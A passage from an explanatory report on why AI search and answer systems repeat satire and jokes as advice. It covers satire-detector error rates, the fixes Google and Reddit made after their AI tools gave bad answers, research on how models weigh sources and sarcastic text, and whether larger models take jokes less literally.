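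GPT-6 Luna flagged 46.6% of the serious sentences as satire in plain Romanian and 48.5% in the mixed-language set, so mixing languages explains little of the error. More likely, the model guessed "satire" too often because the sentences were short and lacked names or context.

### Why most flags would be wrong

A detector that flags half of all serious text would cause problems anywhere, but how much damage it does depends on how rare jokes are. Suppose an operator scans a million passages and 1% of them, or 10,000, are satire. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured the real share. How many passages the detector gets wrong then depends on its false positive rate, which is the share of serious texts it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate, which is the share of satirical texts it misses.

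On the full mixed-language test set, GPT-6 Luna had a false positive rate of 48.5% and a false negative rate of 10.1%. At those rates:

- It would catch 8,990 of the 10,000 satirical passages.
- It would also flag 480,150 of the 990,000 serious ones.
- Of the 489,140 flagged passages, under 2% would be satire.

The table repeats the calculation for other detectors. The error rates for *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* follow from its published averages, and those for Stöckl come from his test on familiar publishers.

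| Detector | False positive rate | False negative rate | Satire caught | Serious passages flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, prompted, Romanian sentences | 48.5% | 10.1% | 8,990 | 480,150 | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, prompted, Romanian sentences | 27.8% | 32.6% | 6,740 | 275,220 | 2.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned, Romanian sentences | 22.2% | 21.7% | 7,830 | 219,780 | 3.4% |
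| *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, English articles from new satirical sites | about 0.9% | about 24% | about 7,600 | about 9,000 | about 46% |
| Stöckl, German articles from familiar publishers | about 0.1% | about 5% | about 9,500 | about 900 | about 91% |

Fine-tuned Gemma had the best macro-F1 of any model on the Romanian test, but with 99 serious passages for every satirical one, about 29 of every 30 flags would be wrong. When satire is that rare, the share of flags that are right depends mainly on the false positive rate. For half the flags to be right, a detector that catches 80% of the satire could wrongly flag no more than about 8 in every 1,000 serious passages. Published studies often report accuracy or an F-score on a test set with far more satire than the web contains, and an operator can't tell from either number whether a detector meets that standard.

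The rates for Romanian sentences probably do not carry over to English web pages. Whole English articles should be easier to classify because they usually include names, models have seen far more English than Romanian in training, and an article gives the satirist many chances to include something absurd. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis* argued that the signs of satire tend to gather in particular paragraphs, so a detector with the full text can find them, while one with a single sentence will often miss them. The detector in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* was trained with satire from *The Onion* and *The Spoof* and still labelled 96.8% of articles correctly when the satire came from three other sites.

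That result is also limited because the serious articles in the test were professional news reports, which look quite different from amateur satire and from most household advice. Forum posts are informal, often odd, and sometimes sarcastic about one thing while sincere about another, so a detector trained on news might flag many of them. In a retrieval system, the detector might also get only a three-sentence passage, which is closer to the Romanian test than to the English one.

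The harm from a false alarm depends on what the operator does with flagged passages. Deleting every passage that GPT-6 Luna flagged would remove almost half of the serious material, including many correct answers to users' questions. Deleting those flagged by fine-tuned Gemma would remove 22%. A developer might accept that loss in training data, but 2,170 satirical passages would still get through. An operator might instead keep the passage and attach the flag as a warning to the model that writes the answer, but a warning that is wrong 98% of the time would give the model little useful information.

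### Sarcasm and short jokes

Sarcasm is harder to detect than satire in one respect, because a sarcastic remark may be a single line that makes sense only as a reply to something else. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven large language models of the time with smaller models fine-tuned to detect sarcasm, using six collections of tweets and debate posts. The fine-tuned models did better overall. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, averaged 71.3 across the collections.

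GPT-4 Turbo was the exception on some datasets. With a plain prompt, it scored 78.7 on a set of online debate posts, where RoBERTa scored 69.9, and 76.5 on a set of tweets, where RoBERTa scored 72.0. The prompted models did worse on two other datasets in which only about 15% of the texts were sarcastic. This is consistent with the models labeling too many texts as sarcastic, which lowers scores slightly when half the texts are sarcastic and much more when few are, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

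Zhang and colleagues found that showing a model a few labelled examples improved its score by 4.5% on average. Asking it to reason step by step was less useful, and they suggest that people recognise sarcasm by intuition rather than by logical steps. Later results are mixed. Smădu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Arabic and English satire in which step-by-step prompting was important for a high score, but in their own tests it helped some models and harmed others.

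*SarcasmBench* is mainly of historical interest now, since every large model it tested has successors. Its labels also look less reliable now. Three of its six collections began with tweets that their writers had tagged with words such as #sarcasm. Human annotators reviewed two of these, and Zhang and colleagues found and removed 7,804 unreliable tweets from the third. Oprea and Magdy's work on tagged tweets suggested that a detector trained on such labels learns when people use the tag, which only roughly matches when they are sarcastic.

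*Deceptive Humor* (Reddy, Biradar and Saumya, 2025) suggests that recent work on humour still has these problems. The researchers collected false claims from fact-checking websites and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into 9,000 jokes in English and four Indian languages. Detectors had to grade each joke as subtle, moderate or overt satire. The best detector graded 44% of the English jokes correctly, compared with about a third for guessing. People who labelled the test jokes agreed only modestly with ChatGPT-4o's grades, so part of the difficulty lies in the labels.

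Like WISE, the study includes no serious texts, so it cannot show whether a detector would mistake sincere advice for humour. Its examples also show that detecting a joke may not be enough. One says that Chinese products never last, except for COVID. A system could correctly recognise this as humour and still absorb the false claim behind it, that China is spreading COVID as a bioweapon. Subtle jokes like this, which Reddy and colleagues describe as close to real-world statements with a mild twist, are also the most likely to be taken as real advice.

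### Simple cues compared with the text

Researchers who study satire detection have deliberately removed the simplest cues from their data. Burfoot and Baldwin deleted publishers' names, dates, places and editorial notes by hand because they expected these to make the task trivial. The collection behind *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* leaves out headlines, publication times and authors for a similar reason. Removing them makes for a better scientific test, but an operator who only wants to keep jokes out of answers should use every available cue. Nobody appears to have measured how well the site, date, forum name and replies would work for this, alone or together, so their value has to be judged from individual cases.

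The site that published a text is the strongest cue that it is satire. *Identifying Nuances in Fake News vs. Satire* (2019) reports that Facebook lets a post count as satire if it comes from "a page or domain that is a known satire publication". A list of such sites will rarely flag a serious page. It would have flagged the *Beaverton* article about Cape Breton's time zone, but not the copied rock article or the roundabout prank.

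A date of 1 April is a much weaker cue, since most jokes appear on other days. But it can remain when other cues are lost, as it did in the news agency's copy of the roundabout story.

A forum's name can show that jokes are common there, which makes a detector's flags more likely to be correct. If half the posts on a joke forum are jokes, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's flags would be correct, at the same error rates that made it almost useless across a million ordinary passages. But an operator might then do better to exclude the whole forum as a source for serious answers. The name doesn't help on general forums, where a joke is most likely to appear next to good advice.

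Replies can show that people who know the subject took a comment as a joke, as the condolences did in the smoke alarm example. They can also offer a sensible alternative that makes the joke look strange, like the top comment in the pizza thread. But many pages have no replies, and in the Angus Steakhouse campaign other users joined in the joke.

Text detectors are most useful where these cues fail. No list of satirical sites would have included ResFrac, but its copy of the rock article was still absurd in a way that a good detector can recognize from the whole page. A one-line comment about glue would give the detector far less evidence.

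## Choosing sources and reading them for intent at answer time

Retrieval gives an operator a second chance to stop a joke that got past the filters on training data, because the page and its address are still available when a user asks a question. The operator must decide whether to answer at all, which sources to admit, how to present them to the model, and when to overrule them. The order matters because each step can remove information that the next one needs, such as the name of the forum a post came from.

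### Whether to answer at all

A search engine ranks whatever pages exist, so one comes first even when none is good. A joke has to outrank thousands of serious pages on a common question, but it may have no competition in a data void. For the question about eating rocks, an ordinary results page would have shown a short, odd list of links, whereas the AI Overview turned the top of that list into a paragraph of advice.

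Some voids exist because the answer is too obvious for serious writers to cover, such as whether to eat rocks. Breaking news also creates voids, since jokes about an event can appear before the first proper report. A void can fill with the wrong material, as it did when news stories about glue on pizza caused the advice to reappear.

Counting the pages that match a question is therefore a poor test of whether to answer it. A system would do better to count independent, serious sources and decline to answer when there are too few. However, people with obscure but sensible questions could then get no answer. For example, the only advice on a fault in a 30-year-old boiler may be one forum post by someone who repaired the same model.

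As one of its fixes in May 2024, Google also improved its detection of "nonsensical queries" that should not get an AI Overview. *Phare* (2025), a safety test for language models, separates two cases that show the limits of this approach. In one, the question assumes something made up, and a good answer does not accept the premise. In the other, the question is serious and only the answer is satirical. A filter for nonsensical questions might block "how much glue to add to pizza", but it would have no reason to block "cheese not sticking to pizza".

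### The repairs at Google and Reddit

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes after the glue and rock answers and described some of them. Reddit made a narrower fix in October 2025, after its AI tool suggested kratom and heroin for pain.

| Repair | Answer it might have stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI Overview for nonsensical questions | A rock every day | Odd but sincere questions go unanswered, such as one from a parent whose toddler has eaten gravel |
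| Google: less satire and humour among the sources | A rock every day, if the system recognised the copy as satire | Very little, except on questions about comedy |
| Google: less user-generated content where it could mislead | Glue in pizza sauce | The loss of first-hand advice that exists nowhere else |
| Google: tighter limits on health questions | Dangerous remedies from any kind of source | Users have to compare the pages themselves |
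| Reddit: no "Related Answers" on sensitive topics | The kratom suggestion | Members of health forums lose pointers to useful discussions |

The limit on user-generated content probably has the biggest drawback. Google applied it only to answers that could offer misleading advice, and did not explain how its systems identify them. The topic of the question is an unreliable guide, because a question about cheese is an ordinary cooking question, and the danger arises only when the answer recommends glue. A system therefore has to check the draft answer as well as the question.

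Google gave no figures for how many bad answers its repairs prevented or how many useful ones they removed. It reported content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview, but that figure covers things like harmful or obscene content and would not include a false claim about a town's roundabouts. The limit on satire was also incomplete, since Google still cited the *Beaverton* article about Cape Breton's time zone a year later.

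Reddit Answers already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities, along with some mature topics, according to Engadget. Reddit's fix removed related answers on sensitive topics from conversation pages. This addresses unrequested suggestions, such as the one about kratom, but the heroin answer came from a direct question, which Reddit's statement did not cover. Moderators, who are often best placed to spot a joke or a dangerous claim, still could not turn the tool off in their own forums or flag a bad answer. One answer about fever in newborns mixed potentially dangerous advice with sound advice, which makes the error harder for a parent to notice.

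An operator can't rely on the model to decline to answer when sources conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of an invented person, place or product, with nothing to indicate which was right, and included "Can't be answered" as an option. Eight of the models gave that option an average probability below 10%, and only one gave it more than 50%. Naming a source for each description made little difference for most models. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had to answer without reasoning first, so current systems may decline more often.

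### Which sources to admit

A quality score does not reliably keep jokes out, because a page can be excellent without being serious. Google (2025) tells the people who rate its search results to work out a page's purpose and then judge how well the page achieves it. Entertainment counts as a worthwhile purpose, and "encyclopedia pages are not necessarily higher quality than humor pages." One example of a worthwhile page comes from a site where people post photos with mouths drawn on them. By that standard, a good *Onion* article deserves a good rating, which makes sense for someone who wants to read satire but does not help a system that is searching for advice.

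The guidelines are stricter about topics that could seriously affect someone's health, safety or finances, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life". When to go to the emergency room is a clear example, how often to replace a toothbrush is borderline, and how often to wash jeans doesn't count. Google uses the ratings to compare versions of its search engine, and even on these topics they don't directly affect how a page appears in results.

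Google has revised its guidelines for search quality raters without making jokes a separate concern. Google (2023) expanded its advice on rating forum pages six months before AI Overviews reached all US users. The September 2025 edition added examples of AI Overviews but left the overall rating guidance unchanged, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

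Publishers could also label satire themselves. Many websites describe their pages to search engines with terms from schema.org, a shared vocabulary. In April 2012, Dan Brickley wrote to a mailing list about web vocabularies to suggest adding the term SatiricalArticle, but he doubted that it would catch on. He reasoned that satirical publishers presumably get much of their traffic from people who share shocking "news", and that a label would slow this sharing. Gebhard (2012) replied that an existing field for an article's genre could include satire instead.

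Schema.org added the term *SatiricalArticle* for articles that are "unlikely to be literally true", and lists it among its pending additions. There is little sign that search engines depend on it. The title of Google's guide for publishers, *Article (Article, NewsArticle, BlogPosting) structured data*, lists three types, none of them for satire, and nobody seems to have published a count of pages that use the label.

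Even a widely used label would miss the cases that cause the most trouble, which are copied satire and hoaxes. The label sits in a page's code, so ResFrac would have had to add it again when it copied the rock article, and a hoaxer would never use it. Schema.org has a second term, *SatireOrParodyContent*, for people who review images and videos. This term handles copying better, because its definition treats satire reshared without its context as more likely to belong under "missing context".

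An operator could instead have a language model judge whether each page is credible. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) measured one drawback of this approach by asking four models whether real articles were real or fake. GPT-5.2 wrongly rejected celebrity news 8.8 percentage points more often than hard news, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so 10.1 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

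Rewriting the celebrity stories in the style of hard news changed the results only slightly and inconsistently, so tone was not the main reason. In the errors Lai examined, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Forum advice is full of such claims, so a model that treated them the same way might reject the boiler repair along with the jokes. Changing the prompt may help. When Lai told DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker for entertainment news, it made about half as many false alarms and caught about as many fakes, but GPT-5.2 hardly improved. The models received only the text of each article, and a real system could also give them the source.

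### How names and repetition influence a model

The name of a source can change which claim a model accepts. Schuster and colleagues measured this by comparing the probability of an answer before and after they named the sources:

source preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50%. If that rises to 65% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points.

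All 13 models preferred a claim with a named source to one marked "No source available". Across the group, government agencies ranked highest, then newspapers, with named individuals and social media users at the bottom. Newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers also ranked higher.

This ranking would have worked against the glue comment, but it might have helped the rock article, which appeared on a company's website. Schuster and colleagues had invented all the sources, so the models could judge a newspaper only by its name. A satirical site with a name like a local paper's could also benefit.

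When the same social media user's claim appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government agency's single statement, reversing the earlier ranking. The average preference shifted by 30 points. When two different users made the claim, the shift was 34 points. But when Schuster and colleagues listed both users above a single copy of the claim, the shift was only about 6 points and the models still preferred the agency's statement.

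That result suggests a simple precaution against copied jokes. A system can merge passages that make the same claim and list their sources together, so that ten copies of an April Fools' story don't look like ten independent reports. Schuster and colleagues caution that merging is harder with real pages than with their identical tables.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training worked better on Gemma 3 4B, the one small model it was tested on. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

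A page's content also matters, though not always in ways that would persuade a person. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed a model one paragraph from each side and recorded which side it took. They defined a paragraph's win rate as the share of its pairings in which the model agreed with it.

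They then edited the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more confident tone had little effect or made a paragraph slightly less persuasive. Opening with a statement that the text was about the user's question raised the win rate substantially. The models dated from 2023 and were prompted to use only the supplied text, so they relied less on their own knowledge than they normally would. But if relevance influences models this strongly, a joke reply such as the glue comment has an advantage, because it responds to the same question the user asked.

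A model's stated trust in a source or text does not reliably predict what it will do. Wan and colleagues found little relation between the paragraphs that models rated as convincing and the ones that swayed them. In 38 of 195 comparisons by Schuster and colleagues, a model's stated preference was the opposite of the one it showed when choosing between claims. An operator who wants to know how a system treats satire has to test its answers, because they may not match what it says about satirical sites.

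### Telling a model to read for intent

*Emotional RAG LLMs*, first released in 2024 as *Reading with Intent*, is one of the few direct tests of sarcasm in retrieved text. The researchers gave each model questions that Wikipedia can answer, with ten retrieved passages per question. Language models had rewritten some of the passages sarcastically. Some rewrites kept the facts, and others changed them, including the answer to the question.

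The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly with an ordinary prompt. In the third set, false sarcastic passages came just before the correct ones. In the fourth, the search program chose the passages and their order.

| Passages | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | Mistral-8B | Mistral-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6% | 50.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| All sarcastic but true | 45.4% | 48.9% | 46.3% | 47.0% |
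| False sarcasm placed first | 41.4% | 45.0% | 40.4% | 43.9% |
| False sarcasm ranked by search | 41.6% | 46.2% | 41.3% | 44.4% |

True sarcasm barely changed accuracy, apart from a two-point drop for Llama2-70B. False sarcasm lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 5.9 points when it was placed first. When the false passages came after the correct ones, Llama2-7B did almost as well as with no sarcasm. Putting the most trusted source first might therefore give some protection, at least with a model that gives more weight to earlier passages.

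The study did not include false passages in a neutral tone, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from sarcasm and how much from the wrong facts.

The researchers tried three remedies:

- **A prompt.** It tells the model to consider the intent and connotation of each passage before answering.
- **Sarcasm tags.** A small detector, trained on sarcastic Reddit comments, marks each passage as sarcastic or not. It was right 96.9% of the time on the rewritten passages, though detectors do much worse on many real texts.
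- **Neutral rewriting.** Another model removes the emotion and sarcasm from each passage before the answering model sees it.

This table shows the results for the set with false sarcasm placed first.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Intent prompt and tags | With neutral rewriting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 41.4% | 48.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama2-70B | 45.0% | 42.7% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-8B | 40.4% | 41.0% | 40.4% |
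| Mistral-Large | 43.9% | 44.3% | 43.4% |

The text of *Emotional RAG LLMs* reports that the prompt improved Llama2-70B by 3.9%, but its results table shows lower scores on all four sets. Even on the original passages, the score fell from 50.9% to 47.6%. A follow-up study repeats the lower figures without explaining the difference. The evidence for the prompt therefore comes mostly from Llama2-7B, since the Mistral models gained about half a point in the table above.

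Much of Llama2-7B's gain may have been unrelated to sarcasm. In a separate breakdown, the prompt without tags added 4.4 points on the set with false sarcasm placed first and 3.6 points on the original passages, which contained no sarcasm. The prompt may simply have made the model read more carefully.

The tags alone made almost no difference on the original passages but added 2.4 points when false sarcasm came first. That gain is smaller, but it is better evidence that marking sarcasm helps. On the same set, tags placed after a passage scored 2.2 points higher than tags placed before it.

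Neutral rewriting had mixed results. The follow-up study, *Reading with Intent* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), tested it on the two Llama models and two Qwen2 models. Compared with the prompt and tags alone, rewriting added 2.8 points on average when the passages were sarcastic but true. When they were sarcastic and false, the average hardly changed because a large gain for Llama2-70B offset a loss for Llama2-7B.

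Rewriting joke advice could do harm, because it can remove the signs that the advice is a joke while keeping the advice itself. One example in *Emotional RAG LLMs* begins with a sarcastic post about a Best Buy computer that is "only $1999.99". The rewritten version states the price and drops the mockery. The same method would probably turn the glue comment into a plain instruction to add glue to the sauce, which is what the AI Overview gave its user. A tag is safer because it leaves the original wording in the model's input.

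All of this evidence comes from old models. Llama 2 was released in 2023, and the best current models are much better at explaining satire when asked. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them, so an operator who wants to use an intent prompt should first compare answers with and without it, including on ordinary passages.

### When to overrule a source

A model that would otherwise answer that people can't eat rocks may still repeat a page that recommends eating them. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how often retrieved text overrides a model's own answer. They asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and place names, first without a document and then with one. In some documents, they changed the correct answer by multiplying numbers by between 0.1 and 10 or replacing names with slightly different, clearly fictitious or comical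 ones.

| Model | Followed a wrong document when its own answer was right | Followed a correct document when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

The models followed a document less often when its claim was further from the truth. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. It still answered 20 mg when the document said 3 mg or 300 mg, but it changed its answer to 45 mg when the document gave that dose. It also rejected "Simpsonsopolis" as a person's birthplace but accepted Sevastopol in place of the correct city, Simferopol.

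A model's own knowledge therefore protects best against the jokes that people are least likely to believe. A deadpan joke about a smoke alarm or a medicine is closer to the 45 mg error. The comparison is approximate, because Wu and colleagues put absurd claims into otherwise serious text and did not test humour. Some of their questions also look faulty, such as one that gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, a race that takes over twelve minutes.

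The model's instructions also affect its answers. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 either a strict prompt to use only the document or a loose one to use "reasonable judgment" based on what it knew. The model followed the document less often with the loose prompt. Operators have good reason to use strict prompts, which discourage a model from making things up, but under such a prompt the model is also supposed to ignore its knowledge that glue is not food. Google's rule that AI Overviews show only what top results support may have had a similar effect on the rock and glue answers.

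More documents can help too. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the original one, GPT-4o followed the wrong answer 38% of the time instead of 58%. But the extra text also lowered accuracy with a correct document, from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus.

They also tested an automatic rule for overruling a document. The system asks the question with and without the document and records the average probability that the model gave to the words of each answer. Answers based on a document nearly always get high probabilities, so the rule compares percentiles:

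use the answer without the document if percentile(p_without) > percentile(p_with)

For example, an answer given without a document might have a probability of 80% and be at the 70th percentile among answers given without one. The answer given with the document might have a probability of 95% but be only at the 40th percentile among answers given with one. The system would then ignore the document.

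With this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, and it wrongly followed the document about two-thirds less often. It also became four times as likely to reject a correct document, though from only about 2%. The rule requires the model to answer every question twice, and it needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that a language model's confidence did not properly reflect how unreliable its evidence was. A model may assign an answer a high probability only because the answer matches the page, even if the page is a joke.

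How readily a system should overrule a page depends on how accurate its model is on the subject. GPT-4o answered 8.8% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97.1% with a correct one, so its own answer was rarely a good reason to reject a news report. On drug doses, it scored 57.8% without a document and 86.3% with a correct one. If the page and the model give different doses, neither is reliable enough to settle the question, so the system should consult a medical reference or decline to answer.

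## Whether larger and newer models take fewer jokes literally

A model that knows the right dose of a medicine has a reason to reject a joke about it, so a model that knows more should need less protection. That makes it tempting to wait for the next release. But "larger and newer" can mean at least four different changes:

- more parameters, which let a model store more of what it reads
- more training text, or more recent text
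- better post-training
- more reasoning or searching before the model answers

A new product usually changes several of these at once, and companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to separate their effects. Some older experiments do separate them and so remain useful, even though newer models score higher.

### When larger models were less truthful

The best-known evidence against relying on size is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they believe a superstition, a conspiracy theory or another popular error. Within most families of models, the largest version was the least truthful. The best model tested, the largest version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who could use the internet.

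| Who answered | True | Informative | Both true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, prompted to be truthful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| A person | 94% | – | 87% |

A larger model could repeat false claims more often because it predicts its training text more accurately. Before post-training, a language model learns only to predict what people write. Suppose 60% of the pages that answer a question repeat a false claim and 40% give the right answer. A weak model has learned neither answer well and may give an irrelevant one. A better model gives the false claim a probability closer to 60%, and if the system always picks the most likely answer, it will repeat the claim every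 time. Lin and colleagues call a false answer learned this way an imitative falsehood.

Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. Another example involves an actual joke. Asked whether the US senator Ted Cruz has a secret identity, the three smaller models gave true answers, but the largest answered that he was the Zodiac Killer, an old internet joke about murders that took place before Cruz was born.

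Larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so odd wording does not explain the result. A more serious objection is that the researchers had thrown out questions that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right. But on the 380 questions they wrote without first testing them on that model, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.284 for the largest.

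The decline was probably real but smaller than the headline figures. An answer such as "I have no comment" counted as true, and small models often said nothing useful. The share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall with size. The prompt that raised the largest model's score to 58% also did so mostly by making its answers less informative. However, larger models still did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question.

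The imitation argument implies that larger models will repeat joke advice mainly where a joke dominates what people have written, either because it has spread widely or because little else has been written on the topic. It does not imply that a larger model will learn to recommend glue on pizza, since far more people have written sincere advice about cheese. Imitation can even help, because a model that predicts text well has to learn that the same question gets different answers in a cookbook and on a joke forum.

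### What post-training did to the result

Lin and colleagues later added results for four newer models, all of which did better than the original GPT-3. None of the four differed only in size:

- Anthropic had trained its model to behave as if a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers were always present.
- OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on people's preferences.
- Gopher's developers had filtered its training data more heavily in favour of high-quality, scientific sources.
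- WebGPT could search the web before answering.

On the multiple-choice version, the largest Anthropic, InstructGPT and Gopher models began to improve with size. Without the built-in prompt, Anthropic's model went back to getting worse as it grew, which suggests that the extra training, not size alone, had reversed the trend.

The improvement was slow. If it had continued in a straight line, an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters would have scored 48%, compared with 95% for a person. Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice and warned that they were extrapolating from only three data points.

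WebGPT came closest to the human score but still fell well short. Searching should help with popular misconceptions, because serious websites have refuted most of them. It may not help with a joke in a data void, since Google's system found the advice to eat rocks by searching.

A high score on these questions would mean less today, because the questions and answers have been public since 2021 and newer models may have been trained on them. The famous jokes have the same problem. A 2026 model may refuse to recommend glue on pizza because its training data included news reports about that mistake.

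### Explaining Australian and American satire

Newer models are much better at explaining satire. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues compared four open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters with two versions of GPT-5.6. The small models explained up to 500 articles each from *The Betoota Advocate*, an Australian satirical site, and *The Onion*. The GPT-5.6 models explained 100 Betoota articles. Gemini 3 Flash scored each answer from 1 to 5 on whether it identified the real event, person or habit that the article mocked, and on whether it explained how the satire worked.

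The researchers tried a plain prompt and one based on the literary critic Wayne Booth's idea of the unreliable narrator. In the second prompt, they told the model that a satirical article has a narrator who reports absurd events with a straight face, while the writer believes something else. They then asked it to name the type of narrator, state what the narrator claims and what the writer believes, and explain how the gap between the two creates the satire. The table shows the scores for Betoota articles.

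| Model | Real target, plain prompt | Real target, narrator prompt | Explanation, plain prompt | Explanation, narrator prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.76 | 1.97 | 2.75 | 3.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.03 | 2.14 | 2.31 | 3.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.68 | 1.97 | 2.83 | 3.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.08 | 4.14 | 4.91 | 5.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.48 | 4.54 | 4.98 | 5.00 |

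The narrator prompt improved the small models' explanations but hardly changed how well they identified the real target. A prompt with the same four steps but no narrator vocabulary did better in seven of eight comparisons, so the improvement did not depend on literary theory. The steps may have helped the models reason, or they may only have produced longer answers in a form that the judge scored higher.

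Roughly half of the small models' answers got the lowest score for the target, often because they treated the article's inventions as fact. A model can explain that a text is satirical and still treat part of it as fact. One article was about a woman who stops scrolling on her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. A model gave this invented character 38,000 Instagram followers and a career in recruitment, yet the same answer explained the satire well enough to score 5. Another article called Canada a struggling "minnow" of the Winter Olympics, and the model treated that premise as true while explaining the joke in general terms.

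The scores have weaknesses. Three of the researchers checked 50 answers from Llama-3.1-8B by hand. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, they agreed well about the real target (0.78), but poorly about the quality of the explanation (0.36) and not at all about whether the model had described the narrator's claims correctly (−0.11). They did not check any GPT-5.6 answers, so the near-perfect explanation scores depend entirely on another AI model's ratings. The gap in identifying the target is better evidence, because the researchers agreed about that score and the GPT-5.6 models more than doubled it.

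Web search probably does not explain the gap, since every model could use it and the GPT-5.6 models mostly answered without it. The study cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of newer training text or better post-training. Familiarity with similar satire may help. Every small model identified the type of narrator more accurately in *The Onion* than in Betoota, perhaps because it had seen more American satire in training. The two sites also differ in style and subject, which could also explain the difference.

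Both prompts mentioned "the joke" and told the model that it was an expert at analysing satire, so no model had to notice for itself that an article was satirical. The study therefore cannot show whether GPT-5.6 would recognise the satire if a search tool returned a Betoota article in response to a serious question.

### Implied meaning by size and training

Understanding a joke often depends on working out what someone means from something they did not say. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested a simple form of this skill with 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party on Friday and he replies, "I have to work." For most models, the researchers compared two versions of the exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". The model was right if

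P(exchange ending in the correct meaning) > P(exchange ending in the wrong meaning)

Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. Without post-training or worked examples, even very large models did little better than guessing. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57.7%, and BLOOM, which is about the same size, scored 54.2%. Size mattered more after the right post-training. The table shows comparisons in which mainly one thing changed.

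| What changed | Models compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | OpenAI's smallest and largest models in one post-trained series | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Post-training | Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model without and with it | 65.1% | 75.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4 | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | text-davinci-001, an early OpenAI model | 74.5% | 67.3% |

The type of post-training also made a difference. The successful models were trained on data in which each example had its own instruction. Models trained with one instruction for a whole set of examples did much worse, as did a model fine-tuned on conversations. Ruis and colleagues could not see exactly how OpenAI and Cohere had trained their models, so they inferred this explanation from the scores.

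Reasoning helped GPT-4 interpret some replies that look negative at first. In one exchange, a person asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears, "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is a bus. GPT-4 misinterpreted the reply with all six versions of the prompt when it answered directly, but interpreted it correctly with five of the six when it reasoned first.

These results show that models can learn to look past the literal words, but a yes-or-no reply is much easier to interpret than a deadpan joke, because the test always includes the question being answered and an instruction to interpret the reply. GPT-4 reached the human average years ago, so newer models probably have little room to improve on this test.

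### Trick questions and nonsense with a point

*When LLMs Meet Cunning Texts* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder test, FLUB, built from 834 trick questions and humorous remarks from the Chinese forum Ruozhiba. Models had to choose the correct explanation of each from four options. The Qwen models improved with size, from 38.5% at 7 billion parameters to 42.6% at 14 billion and 58.6% at 72 billion, but the larger of two Baichuan models scored lower than the smaller one (37.1% against 43.2%). GPT-4 Turbo scored 79.4%, and people scored 93.4%.

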